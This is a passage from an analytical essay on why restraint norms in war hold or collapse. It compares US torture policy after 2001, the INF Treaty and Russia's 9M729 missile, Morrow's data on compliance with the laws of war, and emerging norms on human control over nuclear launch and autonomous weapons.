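The Justice Department withdrew the memo's definition of torture within weeks of the leak. The replacement memo, issued in December 2004, called torture abhorrent, but a footnote said that the techniques already approved were still legal. Department lawyers approved waterboarding again in May 2005. The new definition changed the government's stated view of the law but not what interrogators were allowed to do.

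Congress went further in December 2005 with the Detainee Treatment Act, which banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody anywhere. The act also limited military interrogators to the methods in the army's published field manual, but the manual did not bind the CIA. It gave officials a legal defence for what they had already done, which Schmidt and Sikkink describe as retroactive immunity. When Congress tried to extend the manual to the CIA in 2008, Bush vetoed the bill.

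In January 2009, two days after taking office, President Barack Obama issued an executive order that limited the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army Field Manual and told the agency to close its prisons. Because the next president could have cancelled that order, Congress wrote the limit into law in 2015, after a Senate vote of 78 to 21, and required the government to give the Red Cross prompt access to prisoners.

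These repairs replaced a judgement about pain with a list of permitted methods. An interrogator who uses a method that is not in the manual has broken the rule, regardless of how much pain it causes. The government can revise the manual, but the 2015 law requires it to stay public and to exclude the use or threat of force.

No American official who designed or approved the programme has faced criminal charges in the United States. Obama's Justice Department closed its last investigation in 2012, and Gina Haspel, who had overseen a secret prison, became director of the CIA in 2018. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on bringing back waterboarding and worse. Schmidt and Sikkink found that he had not done so by the time they wrote, largely because the armed forces and the foreign policy establishment resisted.

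The restored torture ban has not faced a hard test. The CIA last used the harsh interrogation techniques in late 2007, more than a year before Obama's order, and the United States has not suffered an attack on the scale of September 11 since then.

### Did the norm collapse, or only American practice?

Ryder McKeown bases his case for "norm regress" on what happened inside the United States. According to Duck of Minerva, he compared the Bush administration's methods to those of the campaign against landmines, but in reverse. The campaigners had turned a military question into a humanitarian one, while the administration turned a humanitarian question back into a security one. McKeown thought that such a change in a country with a long tradition of the rule of law showed how shallow an apparently settled norm could be.

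Christopher Kutz's *How Norms Die* lists four signs of a norm's decline: officials discuss options they once excluded, weigh the rule against other aims, treat it as an obstacle to get around, and finally stop mentioning it. The first three appeared in Washington in 2002, but the fourth did not, because the administration kept saying that the United States did not torture.

Kutz also argues that limits on force survive best in professional groups that are somewhat insulated from public panic. Events at the Pentagon partly support him. Objections from Alberto Mora, the navy's top civilian lawyer, helped persuade Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to withdraw several harsh techniques at Guantánamo Bay in January 2003, but Rumsfeld approved a revised list that April.

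Schmidt and Sikkink looked for damage to the norm against torture outside the United States. No state left the main treaties against torture, declared the norm dead or praised the practice. After 2000, twenty-six countries formally objected to reservations that would have weakened the Convention against Torture, whereas few had objected before. Schmidt and Sikkink also searched 251,287 leaked American diplomatic cables for what governments said in private, where they had less reason to posture, and found that close allies had repeatedly challenged the American legal position.

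Some allies also made cooperation harder. Concern that prisoners might end up at Guantánamo helped delay the deployment of Dutch special forces to Afghanistan for almost two and a half years. Britain began requiring a formal request for every American intelligence flight through the country. An Italian court convicted twenty-three Americans, in their absence, of kidnapping a man in Milan who was later tortured in Egypt. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against several governments that had helped the CIA, including Poland's.

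European resistance was uneven, however. Poland and Romania had hosted secret prisons, and the European Union made no public statement until December 2006, when it included one in a longer document that attracted little notice. Fear of legal consequences seems to explain much of the resistance, since resistance was strongest where officials thought a court might hold them responsible.

Outside Europe, the results were worse. Average levels of torture around the world stayed roughly flat after 2000, on a scale researchers coded from Amnesty International and US State Department reports. But torture became more common in the forty countries that had taken an active part in the CIA programme than in the rest, although the two groups had not differed significantly before 2001. The democracies among the forty did not get worse. Schmidt and Sikkink examine this effect in more detail in a companion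 study, *Partners in Crime*, and treat it as a harm that the American debate about whether torture "worked" had ignored.

One explanation is that working with the CIA gave some governments permission to abuse prisoners. When an American official complained about torture in the Gambia in 2006, the speaker of its parliament compared his country's policies to those at Guantánamo. Such remarks might only be excuses. Countries that helped the CIA may also have faced growing threats from armed groups at home, which could have led them to torture more even without the American example.

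China, Iran, Syria and Cuba abused prisoners themselves, but by condemning the United States for torture they accepted the norm, at least in words. Max Lesch, of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, argues that violations even helped develop the norm. The UN Committee against Torture found that Israel and the United States had broken the ban in fighting terrorism, then restated in a general comment (reproduced by Atlas of Torture) that the ban is absolute.

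The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because McKeown was writing mainly about American restraint and Schmidt and Sikkink mainly about the international rule. American restraint collapsed for several years. The international rule survived, but it had never restrained most governments very well. Amnesty International reported torture in 141 countries in 2014. If condemnation from states that torture counts as support, a norm can appear strong even when it protects few prisoners.

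### The INF Treaty's limit on missiles

The INF Treaty defined what it banned by a number, the missile's range, rather than leaving it to judgement. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and never to build more. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). It was the first treaty to abolish a whole class of weapons that both sides had deployed and considered vital.

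Both countries kept good substitutes for the banned missiles. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft, and longer-range missiles could hit the same targets. Henry Kissinger told the Senate in 1988 that other Soviet weapons could replace the SS-20, the main missile the Soviet Union was giving up.

Verification of the INF Treaty was unusually thorough at first. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of missiles, inspected each other's bases at short notice and kept permanent monitors outside one missile factory in each country. But inspectors could visit only the sites the treaty listed, and the inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed. From then on, each country depended on its own satellites and other intelligence.

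Range was also hard to check. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before running out of fuel. A cruise missile can turn, circle or fly with a partly filled tank, so a short test flight does not prove that its maximum range is short. Outsiders therefore had to estimate whether a particular missile broke the rule, even though the rule itself was precise.

### The dispute over the 9M729

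Russia probably began developing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. In November 2018 the American director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, explained how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty let both countries test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first fired the 9M729 from such a launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which would have been legal if the missile were meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile ground launcher to less than 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a short-range missile. The two sets of tests together allowed Russia to develop a missile that could fly well over 500 kilometres from a mobile ground launcher.

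American intelligence noticed suspicious activity by 2008. The Obama administration raised it with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014, without naming the missile or giving its evidence. Russia denied everything. After the United States named the missile in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that it existed but said it had flown less than 480 kilometres when fired to its maximum range.

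In January 2019 Russia showed journalists and foreign officers the canister of its 9M729 missile. It also offered to demonstrate the missile's range if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the 9M729. American officials argued that inspecting a missile would not reveal how far it could fly, so even the old inspections might not have settled the dispute.

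The war in Ukraine later produced evidence about the 9M729's range that diplomacy had not. Ukrainian officials said in October 2025 that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine more than twenty times since August, and that one had flown over 1,200 kilometres. If their tracking was right, the missile's range was far over the INF Treaty's limit.

Russia faced few consequences for the breach. Obama's officials wanted to bring it back into compliance, and a US withdrawal would have freed Russia to build such missiles openly. The Trump administration responded modestly in December 2017, with economic restrictions on organisations that had helped to make the missile and research on an American equivalent. Russia was already under much broader sanctions over Ukraine. According to press reports, it had started to deploy the missile a year before these measures, and by December 2018 it had several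 battalions armed with it.

### Why both governments wanted the missiles back

Russia had complained about the treaty for years. Its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave so it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Deep Cuts' *INF Treaty Compliance* explains that Russian critics thought the treaty disadvantaged their country, because other countries' intermediate-range nuclear missiles could reach Russia but not the United States. Russian officials also cited NATO's expansion, missile defences and accurate conventional weapons.

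These missiles had become more useful than they were in 1987. Those of the 1980s were mainly for nuclear war, but a modern cruise missile can destroy an airfield or a command post with an ordinary explosive, so an army can use it without breaking the nuclear taboo. Russia's permitted ground-launched missiles could reach Poland and the Baltic states, but not targets deeper in Europe. Still, the American defence secretary, James Mattis, said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage, because Russia had other ways to attack the same places. Russia perhaps gained only moderately from the violation, but the drawbacks were also moderate.

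China, which had never joined the treaty, gave the United States its own reason to leave. Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. Those missiles could strike American bases and ships in the western Pacific, and the treaty barred the United States from deploying similar missiles on land. In 2007 Russia and the United States had jointly invited other countries to accept the treaty's limits, but none did.

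Trump cited both Russia's violation and China's missiles when he announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States fired a cruise missile from a ground launcher, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The launcher belonged to the same family as those in Romania, and Russia took this as proof of its complaint. American officials said the launchers in Romania lacked the equipment needed to fire such a missile.

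### Deployments since 2019

Deployment was slow at first. Russia proposed that neither side place the missiles in Europe, but NATO rejected the offer because the 9M729 was already there. The pace increased after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine:

- In April 2024 the United States sent Typhon, a ground launcher for Tomahawk cruise missiles, to the Philippines. It was the first American deployment abroad of a system that the treaty would have banned.
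- In November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Lewis and Stein (2024), in *The Oreshnik IRBM*, called it apparently the first use in combat of an intermediate-range ballistic missile.
- In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer felt bound by its own moratorium on deployment. By the end of the year it was stationing the Oreshnik in Belarus, and Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* lists an attempt to find the site.
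- In July 2026 Germany agreed to buy Tomahawks from the United States, according to Bulleri (2026), in *Deutschland kauft Tomahawk-Marschflugkörper in den USA*. These missiles can be fired from ships or from land.

Ukraine has built its own long-range missiles. *Russia Claims First-Ever Ukrainian Ballistic Missile Strike Near Moscow* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) describes Ukraine's growing arsenal for strikes at up to 850 kilometres. In September 2026 the Ukrainian company Fire Point said its Flamingo cruise missiles had hit a chemical plant in Volgograd (Rushton, 2026, *Ukrainian Flamingo missiles strike chemical plant in Russia's Volgograd, Fire Point says*).

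An American-Israeli company wants to build cruise missiles in eastern Germany, according to MOZ's *US-Rüstungsfirma will Marschflugkörper in Sachsen bauen*. YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that European countries are hurrying to produce weapons for attacks deep inside Russia, most of them due from 2027.

### A norm or a bargain?

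The INF limit was mostly a bargain. Each country gave up its missiles because the other did, and neither claimed that ground-launched missiles of that range were wrong in themselves. Other governments did not think China or India was misbehaving by building them. American officials complained that China's missiles put the United States at a disadvantage, not that building them was improper. By contrast, even governments outside the landmine ban felt they had to explain why they kept their mines.

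Russia's denials fit this reading. Russia had openly discussed leaving the treaty, so it was not ashamed of wanting the missiles. It hid the 9M729 to avoid being blamed for breaking a promise or, if it withdrew openly, for ending the treaty. The norm involved was that states should keep their agreements, which is much broader than any limit on missiles.

The limit on land-based nuclear missiles in Europe did resemble a norm of its own. Nearly three million people across Europe protested in October 1983 against new nuclear missiles on the continent, and that opposition outlasted the treaty. In 2019 NATO said it had no intention of deploying land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. Gould (2021), in *NATO members set to say they won’t deploy land-based nukes in Europe*, reported that the allies were about to take that position formally at a summit. The American launchers sent abroad since then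 carry conventional weapons. However, NATO gives up little through this restraint because it can deliver nuclear weapons from aircraft and submarines.

### Why exposure mattered in one case and not the other

The August 2002 memo's definition of torture lasted almost two years while it was secret, but only weeks after it became public. The word "severe" had made the reinterpretation possible. The memo was written for officials who wanted permission, and secrecy had kept anyone else from testing its definition. By contrast, Russia kept building its missile through five years of public US accusations that it was violating the INF Treaty.

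The two cases differ partly in who could punish violations. American officials faced pressure from Congress, newspapers, their own military lawyers and allies whose courts might prosecute accomplices. They could also get intelligence from prisoners without torture, through ordinary interrogation. No Russian court or parliament was going to stop the 9M729 missile. The strongest penalty available to the United States was to leave the treaty and build similar missiles, which would also free Russia from the limit. By 2018 many American officials wanted such missiles anyway, because of China.

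The two limits also differ in how a government can restore them. The United States could stop torturing prisoners without waiting for other countries, and Congress could write the change into permanent law. The United States would gain much less from giving up intermediate-range missiles on its own. A new treaty would need to include at least Russia and China, and perhaps also Ukraine and the European countries that are now buying or building these weapons.

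## Which features go with durability

Torture and the INF missiles bring the number of cases to nine. Landmines count as two because the same ban fared differently before and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nine cases cannot prove that any feature makes norms last, but even one case can disprove a simple claim. For example, one clear rule that collapsed shows that clarity alone does not protect a norm.

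### Nine cases and six features

Each feature has three possible ratings:

| Feature | Should favour restraint | In between | Should favour violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright line | Yes: any instance of the act is a breach | Partly: the act is a breach only under conditions that the rule spells out | No: someone has to judge degree or purpose |
| Visibility | High: other governments normally learn within weeks what happened and who did it | Medium: they learn that something happened, but the violator can dispute who did it or whether it broke the rule | Low: the breach can stay hidden for a year or more |
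| Military value of violation | Low: leaders expected to gain little | Medium: leaders expected a limited gain, or disagreed | High: leaders expected a large advantage |
| Substitute | Yes: permitted means did most of the job | Partly: they did some of it | No: they did little of it |
| Number of hands | Few: only national leaders could order a breach | Some: ship captains, aircrews or local commanders could commit one | Many: small units or individuals could |
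| Fear of retaliation in kind | Strong: leaders expected the same act in return and a serious loss from it | Some: they expected it but thought it bearable | Weak: they did not expect it, or the enemy was already doing it |

The ratings for military value are based on what leaders believed at the time, even where historians later disagreed. The restraint column covers what states did, whether or not they kept endorsing the norm. A question mark means the rating is doubtful.

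| Norm | Did restraint hold? | Bright line | Visibility | Military value | Substitute | Hands | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas between the main powers, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | High | Medium? | Yes | Few | Strong |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1939–45 | No | Partly | Medium | High | No | Some | Weak? |
| City bombing, 1939–45 | No | No | Medium | High | No | Some | Strong |
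| Nuclear use since 1945 | Yes | Yes | High | Medium? | Yes? | Few | Weak? |
| Nuclear tests by the five major powers since 1996 | Yes? | Yes | Medium | Medium? | Partly | Few | Strong? |
| Landmines, states outside the treaty, 1999–2021 | Mostly | Yes | Medium | Low? | Partly | Many | Weak |
| Landmines, Russia's neighbours since 2022 | No? | Yes | Medium | High? | Partly | Many | Weak |
| Torture by the United States after 2001 | No | No | Low | High? | Yes? | Many | Weak |
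| INF missiles | No | Yes | Medium | Medium | Yes | Few | Some |

Some of these ratings average over disagreements or over very different countries. Eisenhower expected nuclear weapons to end the Korean War cheaply, while the Joint Chiefs had seen few useful targets there. India or China would learn much more from new nuclear tests than the United States would. Most governments outside the mine treaty had no land war to fight, but India and Pakistan expected one in 2001 and laid mines, so they would rate high for that year. Russia's neighbours count as a failure because they left the treaty, although nobody has found them laying mines since.

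### Military value and substitutes

All four norms rated high for military value broke. The two landmine rows are the best evidence that military value matters, because it is the only feature whose rating differs between them.

Sean Watts, an American law professor, reached a similar view in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), which covers a much longer history, from ancient bans on poison to the cluster munitions treaty. He looked for qualities in weapons that made states accept or reject legal limits on them. He found that states tend to resist rules on weapons that are effective, widely deployed or likely to upset the balance of power, and on weapons whose wounds military hospitals already know how to treat. A bad public reputation makes a weapon easier to regulate, while novelty can make regulation easier or harder.

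Watts thinks a weapon's effectiveness may matter most, meaning both its power to win battles or wars and its ability to reach enemies that other weapons cannot. Incendiary weapons, for instance, can reach soldiers inside fortifications, and armies have kept the right to use them against troops despite long campaigns about the suffering they cause.

Nuclear weapons are Watts's extreme example of resistance to regulation, because the nuclear powers have refused any specific rule in the law of war on using them. Yet no state has used one in war since 1945. A weapon's value may therefore predict which treaties states will sign better than it predicts how they will act without a treaty.

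The norm against using nuclear weapons is also the most serious exception to the pattern in the table. If Eisenhower's opinion alone decided the rating, nuclear weapons would rate high for military value in Korea, and the norm would have held despite a large expected gain. Military value is the feature that fits the outcomes best, but it is also the hardest to rate, and six of its nine ratings are doubtful. A norm can also fail when the military value of breaking it is low. Russia broke the INF limit for what the American defence secretary considered no significant military advantage.

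Norms also tended to last when there was a substitute for what they restricted, but this pattern is weaker. The two norms without a good substitute, on submarines and city bombing, both collapsed, and all the norms that held had at least a partial one. The ban on blinding lasers also fits. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, attribute its success partly to armies still being allowed to use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. But the limits on torture and INF missiles broke even though good substitutes existed.

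The availability of substitutes also overlaps with military value, because a state that trusts its substitute will see little value in the forbidden act. The American officials who approved torture could have used ordinary interrogation, but they presumably doubted that it would work well or fast enough.

### How many people can break the rule

The political scientist James Morrow used far more cases to test whether compliance depends on how many people are in a position to break a rule. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), he reports that states comply least on issues where individual soldiers have the most scope to commit violations. He describes the data in detail in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), a draft of the book published in 2014 as *Order within Anarchy*.

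The data cover every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case is one state's treatment of one enemy on one issue, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. Morrow and his assistants scored how serious and how frequent the violations were, then sorted the cases into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases with enough evidence, compliance was full in 41 percent, high in 32 percent, low in 21 percent and effectively absent in 6 percent.

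Adding the levels for two enemies gives a score from 2, when both complied fully, to 8, when both ignored the rules:

| Issue | Pairs of enemies | Average combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 2.49 |
| Armistices and ceasefires | 34 | 3.29 |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 3.39 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 3.56 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 4.18 |
| Treatment of the wounded | 59 | 4.24 |
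| Prisoners of war | 85 | 4.64 |
| Treatment of civilians | 90 | 5.09 |

After Morrow allowed for other influences, the order stayed the same except that conduct at sea moved ahead of bombing. Soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it. Pilots and ship captains can break rules on their own, but there are few of them. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a man trying to surrender. Such acts also make retaliation harder to control, because the enemy may not know whether they reflect deliberate policy or poor discipline, an uncertainty Morrow calls "noise".

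The score for gas may slightly overstate compliance. Morrow recorded no use of chemical or biological weapons by either side in 79 of the 102 pairs, but assumed that a state had not used them if the specialist histories did not mention it.

Bombing and conduct at sea score surprisingly well, given how completely restraint in both collapsed in the Second World War. The averages give a minor war between two small air forces the same weight as the war between Britain and Germany, and Morrow found that bloodier wars had worse records. A norm can therefore score well on average but fail in the wars where it would save the most lives.

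The number of hands also says little about the worst violations. Morrow separated violations by individual soldiers from those that were probably or certainly state policy:

| Level of compliance | Violations by individuals | Violations as state policy |
|---|---|---|
| High | 187 | 119 |
| Low | 90 | 105 |
| None worth the name | 4 | 57 |

State policy was behind 57 of the 61 cases at the lowest level. Limiting a weapon to a few people prevents many small breaches, but those people can still decide to abandon the rule altogether, as the American and German governments did with submarines. Among the nine cases, the INF limit broke even though only two governments could break it. Most states outside the mine treaty did not lay mines, even though almost any infantry unit could have.

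### Fear of retaliation

Fear of retaliation is the main rival explanation for restraint, and some scholars think it explains nearly all restraint. Scharre and Lamberth argue that armies in the heat of war hold back because they fear reprisals, not international disapproval. Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, reads Morrow's results similarly, as showing that governments obey the laws of war when retaliation would hurt them more than the violation would help.

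Morrow's data support much of this. Enemies complied at the same level in 54 percent of pairs and differed by more than one level in only 7 percent. Once one side committed its first violation on an issue, the chance that the other side would commit one within five days was almost five in six.

States also broke rules early when their enemies could not retaliate effectively. Morrow examined seventeen cases in which a state committed serious violations much sooner than his statistical model predicted. In at least eleven, he judged that ending restraint favoured the violator even if the victim retaliated. For example, Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians in 1935, when Ethiopia had too few aircraft to retaliate.

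Similar conduct on both sides does not prove that retaliation caused it, since a bitter war may brutalise both armies. Morrow also concedes that when both sides comply, he cannot tell from his data whether fear of the enemy or self-restraint is the reason.

German treatment of prisoners in the Second World War shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a treaty. Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, reports that about 4 percent of Western prisoners died in German camps, compared with 57 percent of Soviet ones. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaty and could expect similar treatment from each other, while the Soviet Union had not ratified it. This fits Morrow's theory very well. But the Nazi leadership also despised Slavs and planned to let millions of them starve, so it might have killed Soviet prisoners on the same scale even if the Soviet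 Union had ratified the treaty.

Fear of retaliation in kind does not easily explain three of the nine cases. It did not stop Britain and Germany from bombing each other's cities, and it cannot account for American restraint towards opponents without nuclear weapons. It also did not stop the United States from adopting unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, although in Morrow's judgement American merchant ships in the Pacific were quite vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Japan never organised such a campaign, but American commanders could not have known in December 1941 that it wouldn't. Fear of retaliation probably did a great deal to keep gas off European battlefields, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a norm to hold.

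### Clear rules

Every norm that held had a bright line, and the three without one (on submarines, city bombing and torture) all broke. The wider record is similar. Scharre and Lamberth summarize attempts at arms control since ancient times, three of which regulate how states may use a weapon instead of banning or limiting it. They judge the submarine rules a failure, the 1980 protocol on landmines unsuccessful and the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons a mixed success.

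The summary also lists complete bans that did not last: the medieval church's ban on crossbows, the 1899 ban on gas shells, and the 1899 and 1907 bans on dropping explosives from balloons. Among the nine cases, Russia's neighbours left the mine treaty and Russia broke the INF limit, although both rules were clear.

Morrow expected clarity to help because enemies who can recognise a violation should know when to respond, but his evidence for this is weak. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, they responded about as strongly to legally doubtful acts as to clear violations, though there were only ten such cases of clear legal dispute, too few to settle the matter. Clarity did strengthen responses when at least one side had not ratified.

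A rule's apparent simplicity may matter more than its actual simplicity. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions begin with flat prohibitions but put complicated exceptions in their definitions. Australia, for example, made sure the cluster munitions treaty would not cover its artillery shells that release two anti-tank charges. Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters put the compromises in the definitions because they understood that a total ban creates a stronger stigma.

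Some complicated limits have lasted for years without a simple public message. The American and Soviet treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, for example, had detailed rules for counting missiles and launchers. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that these treaties worked because there were only two parties and the rules applied in peacetime, when armies were under less pressure to cheat. A bright line therefore seems most needed for limits on what states do during a war.

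### Visibility and enforcement

The evidence that visibility makes a norm durable is mixed. Gas and nuclear use are the only cases rated high for visibility, and the norms against both held. But other governments soon knew that Italy had used gas in Ethiopia and that someone had used it in Syria, and this did not stop further attacks on people who could not retaliate.

Secrecy did not protect most of the violators either. Germany announced the zones where it would sink ships. Exposure curbed American torture but not Russia's missile programme. Visibility seems to help when people who learn of a breach can do something about it.

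Lena Trabucco, of the Centre for Military Studies in Copenhagen, puts more weight on enforcement. She contrasts the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has strong institutions, with the ban on expanding bullets, which she considers fragile because enforcement is weak. Scharre and Lamberth, however, count the bullet ban as successful in limiting battlefield use, and note that neither it nor the Geneva Protocol on gas had a formal verification system. Of the nine cases, the INF Treaty had the most thorough inspections, but it still collapsed several years after those inspections ended. No inspectors enforce the norm against using nuclear weapons.

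Researchers also disagree about whether legal status matters. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that it has little or no bearing on whether an agreement works. Morrow found that, on issues where individuals had little scope to commit violations, both sides complied fully in 57 percent of pairs of states when both had ratified the treaty, compared with 37 percent when neither had. Ratification may not have caused the difference, since states that already intend to comply are more likely to ratify. Morrow sees ratification partly as a signal of that intent. Chilton concludes that pressing reluctant states to ratify would make the signal less useful.

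### Combinations that recur

All four norms that held had a bright line, at least a partial substitute for what they banned, and a value of violation below the highest rating. The INF limit also had all three, but it broke. Its ratings are close to those of the test moratorium. Judging by the table, it should have been easier to keep than the moratorium, because other missiles could replace the banned ones more fully than computers can replace tests of new designs.

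The difference probably comes from factors outside the six features. The INF limit was mostly a bargain, and it left out China. Nearly every government has endorsed the ban on nuclear tests, and the public has opposed testing for decades. A state that resumes testing would have to justify itself to many more governments than Russia did over the INF limit.

Among the norms that failed, the most common combination was high military value and a vague or conditional rule, as with city bombing, torture and the German submarine campaign. In each case a government stretched the rule step by step, or in secret, while claiming to respect it. Russia's neighbours, by contrast, faced a clear ban and withdrew from it openly. A clear rule may therefore have more effect on how a norm fails than on whether it fails.

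None of the six features is strictly necessary for a norm to last. For conduct in war, a bright line comes closest to being necessary, followed by a small or moderate expected gain from breaking the norm, though doubtful ratings make the second finding less certain. Keeping the capability in few hands, having a good substitute and facing an enemy who can retaliate all seem to help. Visibility helps if somebody can punish the violator. Neither the nine cases nor the larger studies suggest that clear wording, close monitoring or a binding treaty is enough on its own.

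### Few cases, and not independent ones

Six features with three ratings each allow 729 combinations, and there are only nine cases. With so few cases, somebody can usually find a pattern that fits.

The cases also influence one another. Three come from the same war, and two concern the same treaty. Morrow found that states that behaved worse than expected on bombing also tended to do so on gas and at sea, so counting those as three separate tests of a theory overstates the evidence. But he found little sign that states answered violations on one issue with violations on another. One norm's failure may therefore damage other norms less than people who fear a general collapse expect.

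Another bias comes from studying famous cases. Scholars study the gas ban because it held in the Second World War and the submarine rule because it did not, so their cases overrepresent dramatic outcomes. Morrow largely avoids this by including every interstate war, but many atrocities in obscure wars went unrecorded. His data also leave out civil wars. Chilton points out that these have become more common than wars between states, so Morrow's results may explain the last century better than this one.

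### Norms that began cheaply

States may agree to ban mainly what they do not want. Governments banned gas shells in 1899 and blinding lasers in 1995, in both cases before any army had deployed them. Watts found that states accept limits more readily on weapons they have not yet built into their forces. A norm may therefore last because it required little of states, and its wording may be clear simply because agreement was easy.

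This objection is strong for blinding lasers and weaker for nuclear tests and landmines, which armed forces had used routinely for decades. But even those limits spread in the 1990s, just after the Cold War, when many governments felt unusually safe. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that many governments thought they were giving up mines they weren't using anyway.

### Value judged with hindsight

A weapon that nobody used was not necessarily useless. Watts suggests that chemical weapons were easy to ban partly because they had never proved very effective. Scharre and Lamberth argue, by contrast, that merely forcing an enemy to fight in gas masks is a real advantage, so many more states would use gas if military value were all that mattered.

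Morrow warns that the opposing argument is circular in the same way when scholars infer a norm from restrained behaviour and then use the norm to explain that behaviour. Relying on what leaders believed beforehand reduces both problems but does not remove them. Leaders who reject a weapon on moral grounds may tell their generals that it would not work, and generals who never trained with it may sincerely think so. Anyone rating these cases also already knows how they ended, which could influence the ratings.

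### When to stop counting

How durable a norm looks can depend on when it is judged. Jeffrey Legro's ranking of prewar norm strength implies that in 1938 the submarine rule looked firmer than the gas ban. The INF Treaty still looked like a success after its first fifteen years. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth rated the mine treaty generally successful, though they noted that Russia's neighbours might regret giving up a useful weapon. Three years later, five of those neighbours had decided to leave the treaty.

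The test moratorium is now about thirty years old, roughly as old as the INF Treaty was when it ended, so its age alone is not much reassurance that it will last.

The opening months of a serious war are an especially hard test of a norm. In Morrow's data, the risk that a state would commit its first violation on an issue was highest on the first day of a war. It fell by more than half within a month and to about an eighth of its original level within a year. A state that sees an advantage in breaking a rule usually breaks it early. Later violations still added up, and the estimated chance of at least one passed 50 percent after two years of fighting.

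## Human control over nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

Governments have only recently begun to write down norms on military AI, so any rating of them is a forecast. The two that have drawn the most diplomatic attention are that a human decides whether to use nuclear weapons and that weapons able to choose their own targets stay under human control. The nuclear norm has a much clearer line, and states have less reason to cross it, but outsiders would find it hard to detect a breach of either norm.

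### Which military uses of AI states could limit

Scharre and Lamberth compiled their history of arms control in 2022 to identify military uses of AI that states might agree to limit. In their account, the success of arms control depends on its desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its horribleness, which includes the suffering and instability it may cause. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can follow it, whether states can verify each other's compliance, and how many states have to agree.

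Scharre and Lamberth rule out a ban on all military AI. "No AI" is less clear than "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI and armies also use it for routine tasks such as predicting when an engine will need repair. They compare such a ban to a promise in the late nineteenth century to fight without industrial technology. Governments did sometimes succeed in limiting particular products of industry, though, so narrow limits on particular uses of AI might work. For weapons still in development, they prefer rules based on a weapon's purpose, like the ban on lasers intended to blind, over rules based on technical details that may soon become outdated. The 1899 ban on gas shells did not cover gas released from canisters, and Germany used that gap in the First World War.

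Compliance is harder to check because the software that makes a missile "smart" is not visible from outside. A government could admit inspectors and, after they left, install different software across a whole fleet far more easily than it could build forbidden missiles. Scharre and Lamberth therefore suggest regulating what outsiders can see, such as how robot ships behave near other vessels, or a weapon's size and range. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. Such a ban is less realistic now that Russia and Ukraine build small attack drones by the million.

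In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) proposed steps that governments could take early. Scharre discussed the future of arms control in Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024), an interview that included cautions about applying traditional ideas of arms control and deterrence to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for scientists to help lead the effort, whereas Lamberth and Scharre had asked only that diplomats include them. Scientists could improve definitions and inspection methods, but they can't make a government want limits on military AI.

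### The launch decision

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. A month later Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

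The 2022 promise extends to "informing" the decision, which includes warning systems and advice, but the word "critical" lets each government judge which of these count. Biden and Xi's formula covers only the decision itself, so it is much closer to a bright line, because either a person or a machine makes the choice.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a broad version of the human-control norm in its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The United Nations recorded 118 votes for the draft and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea and three states without nuclear weapons voted against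 it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) noted that all the nuclear weapons states had opposed the resolution or abstained.

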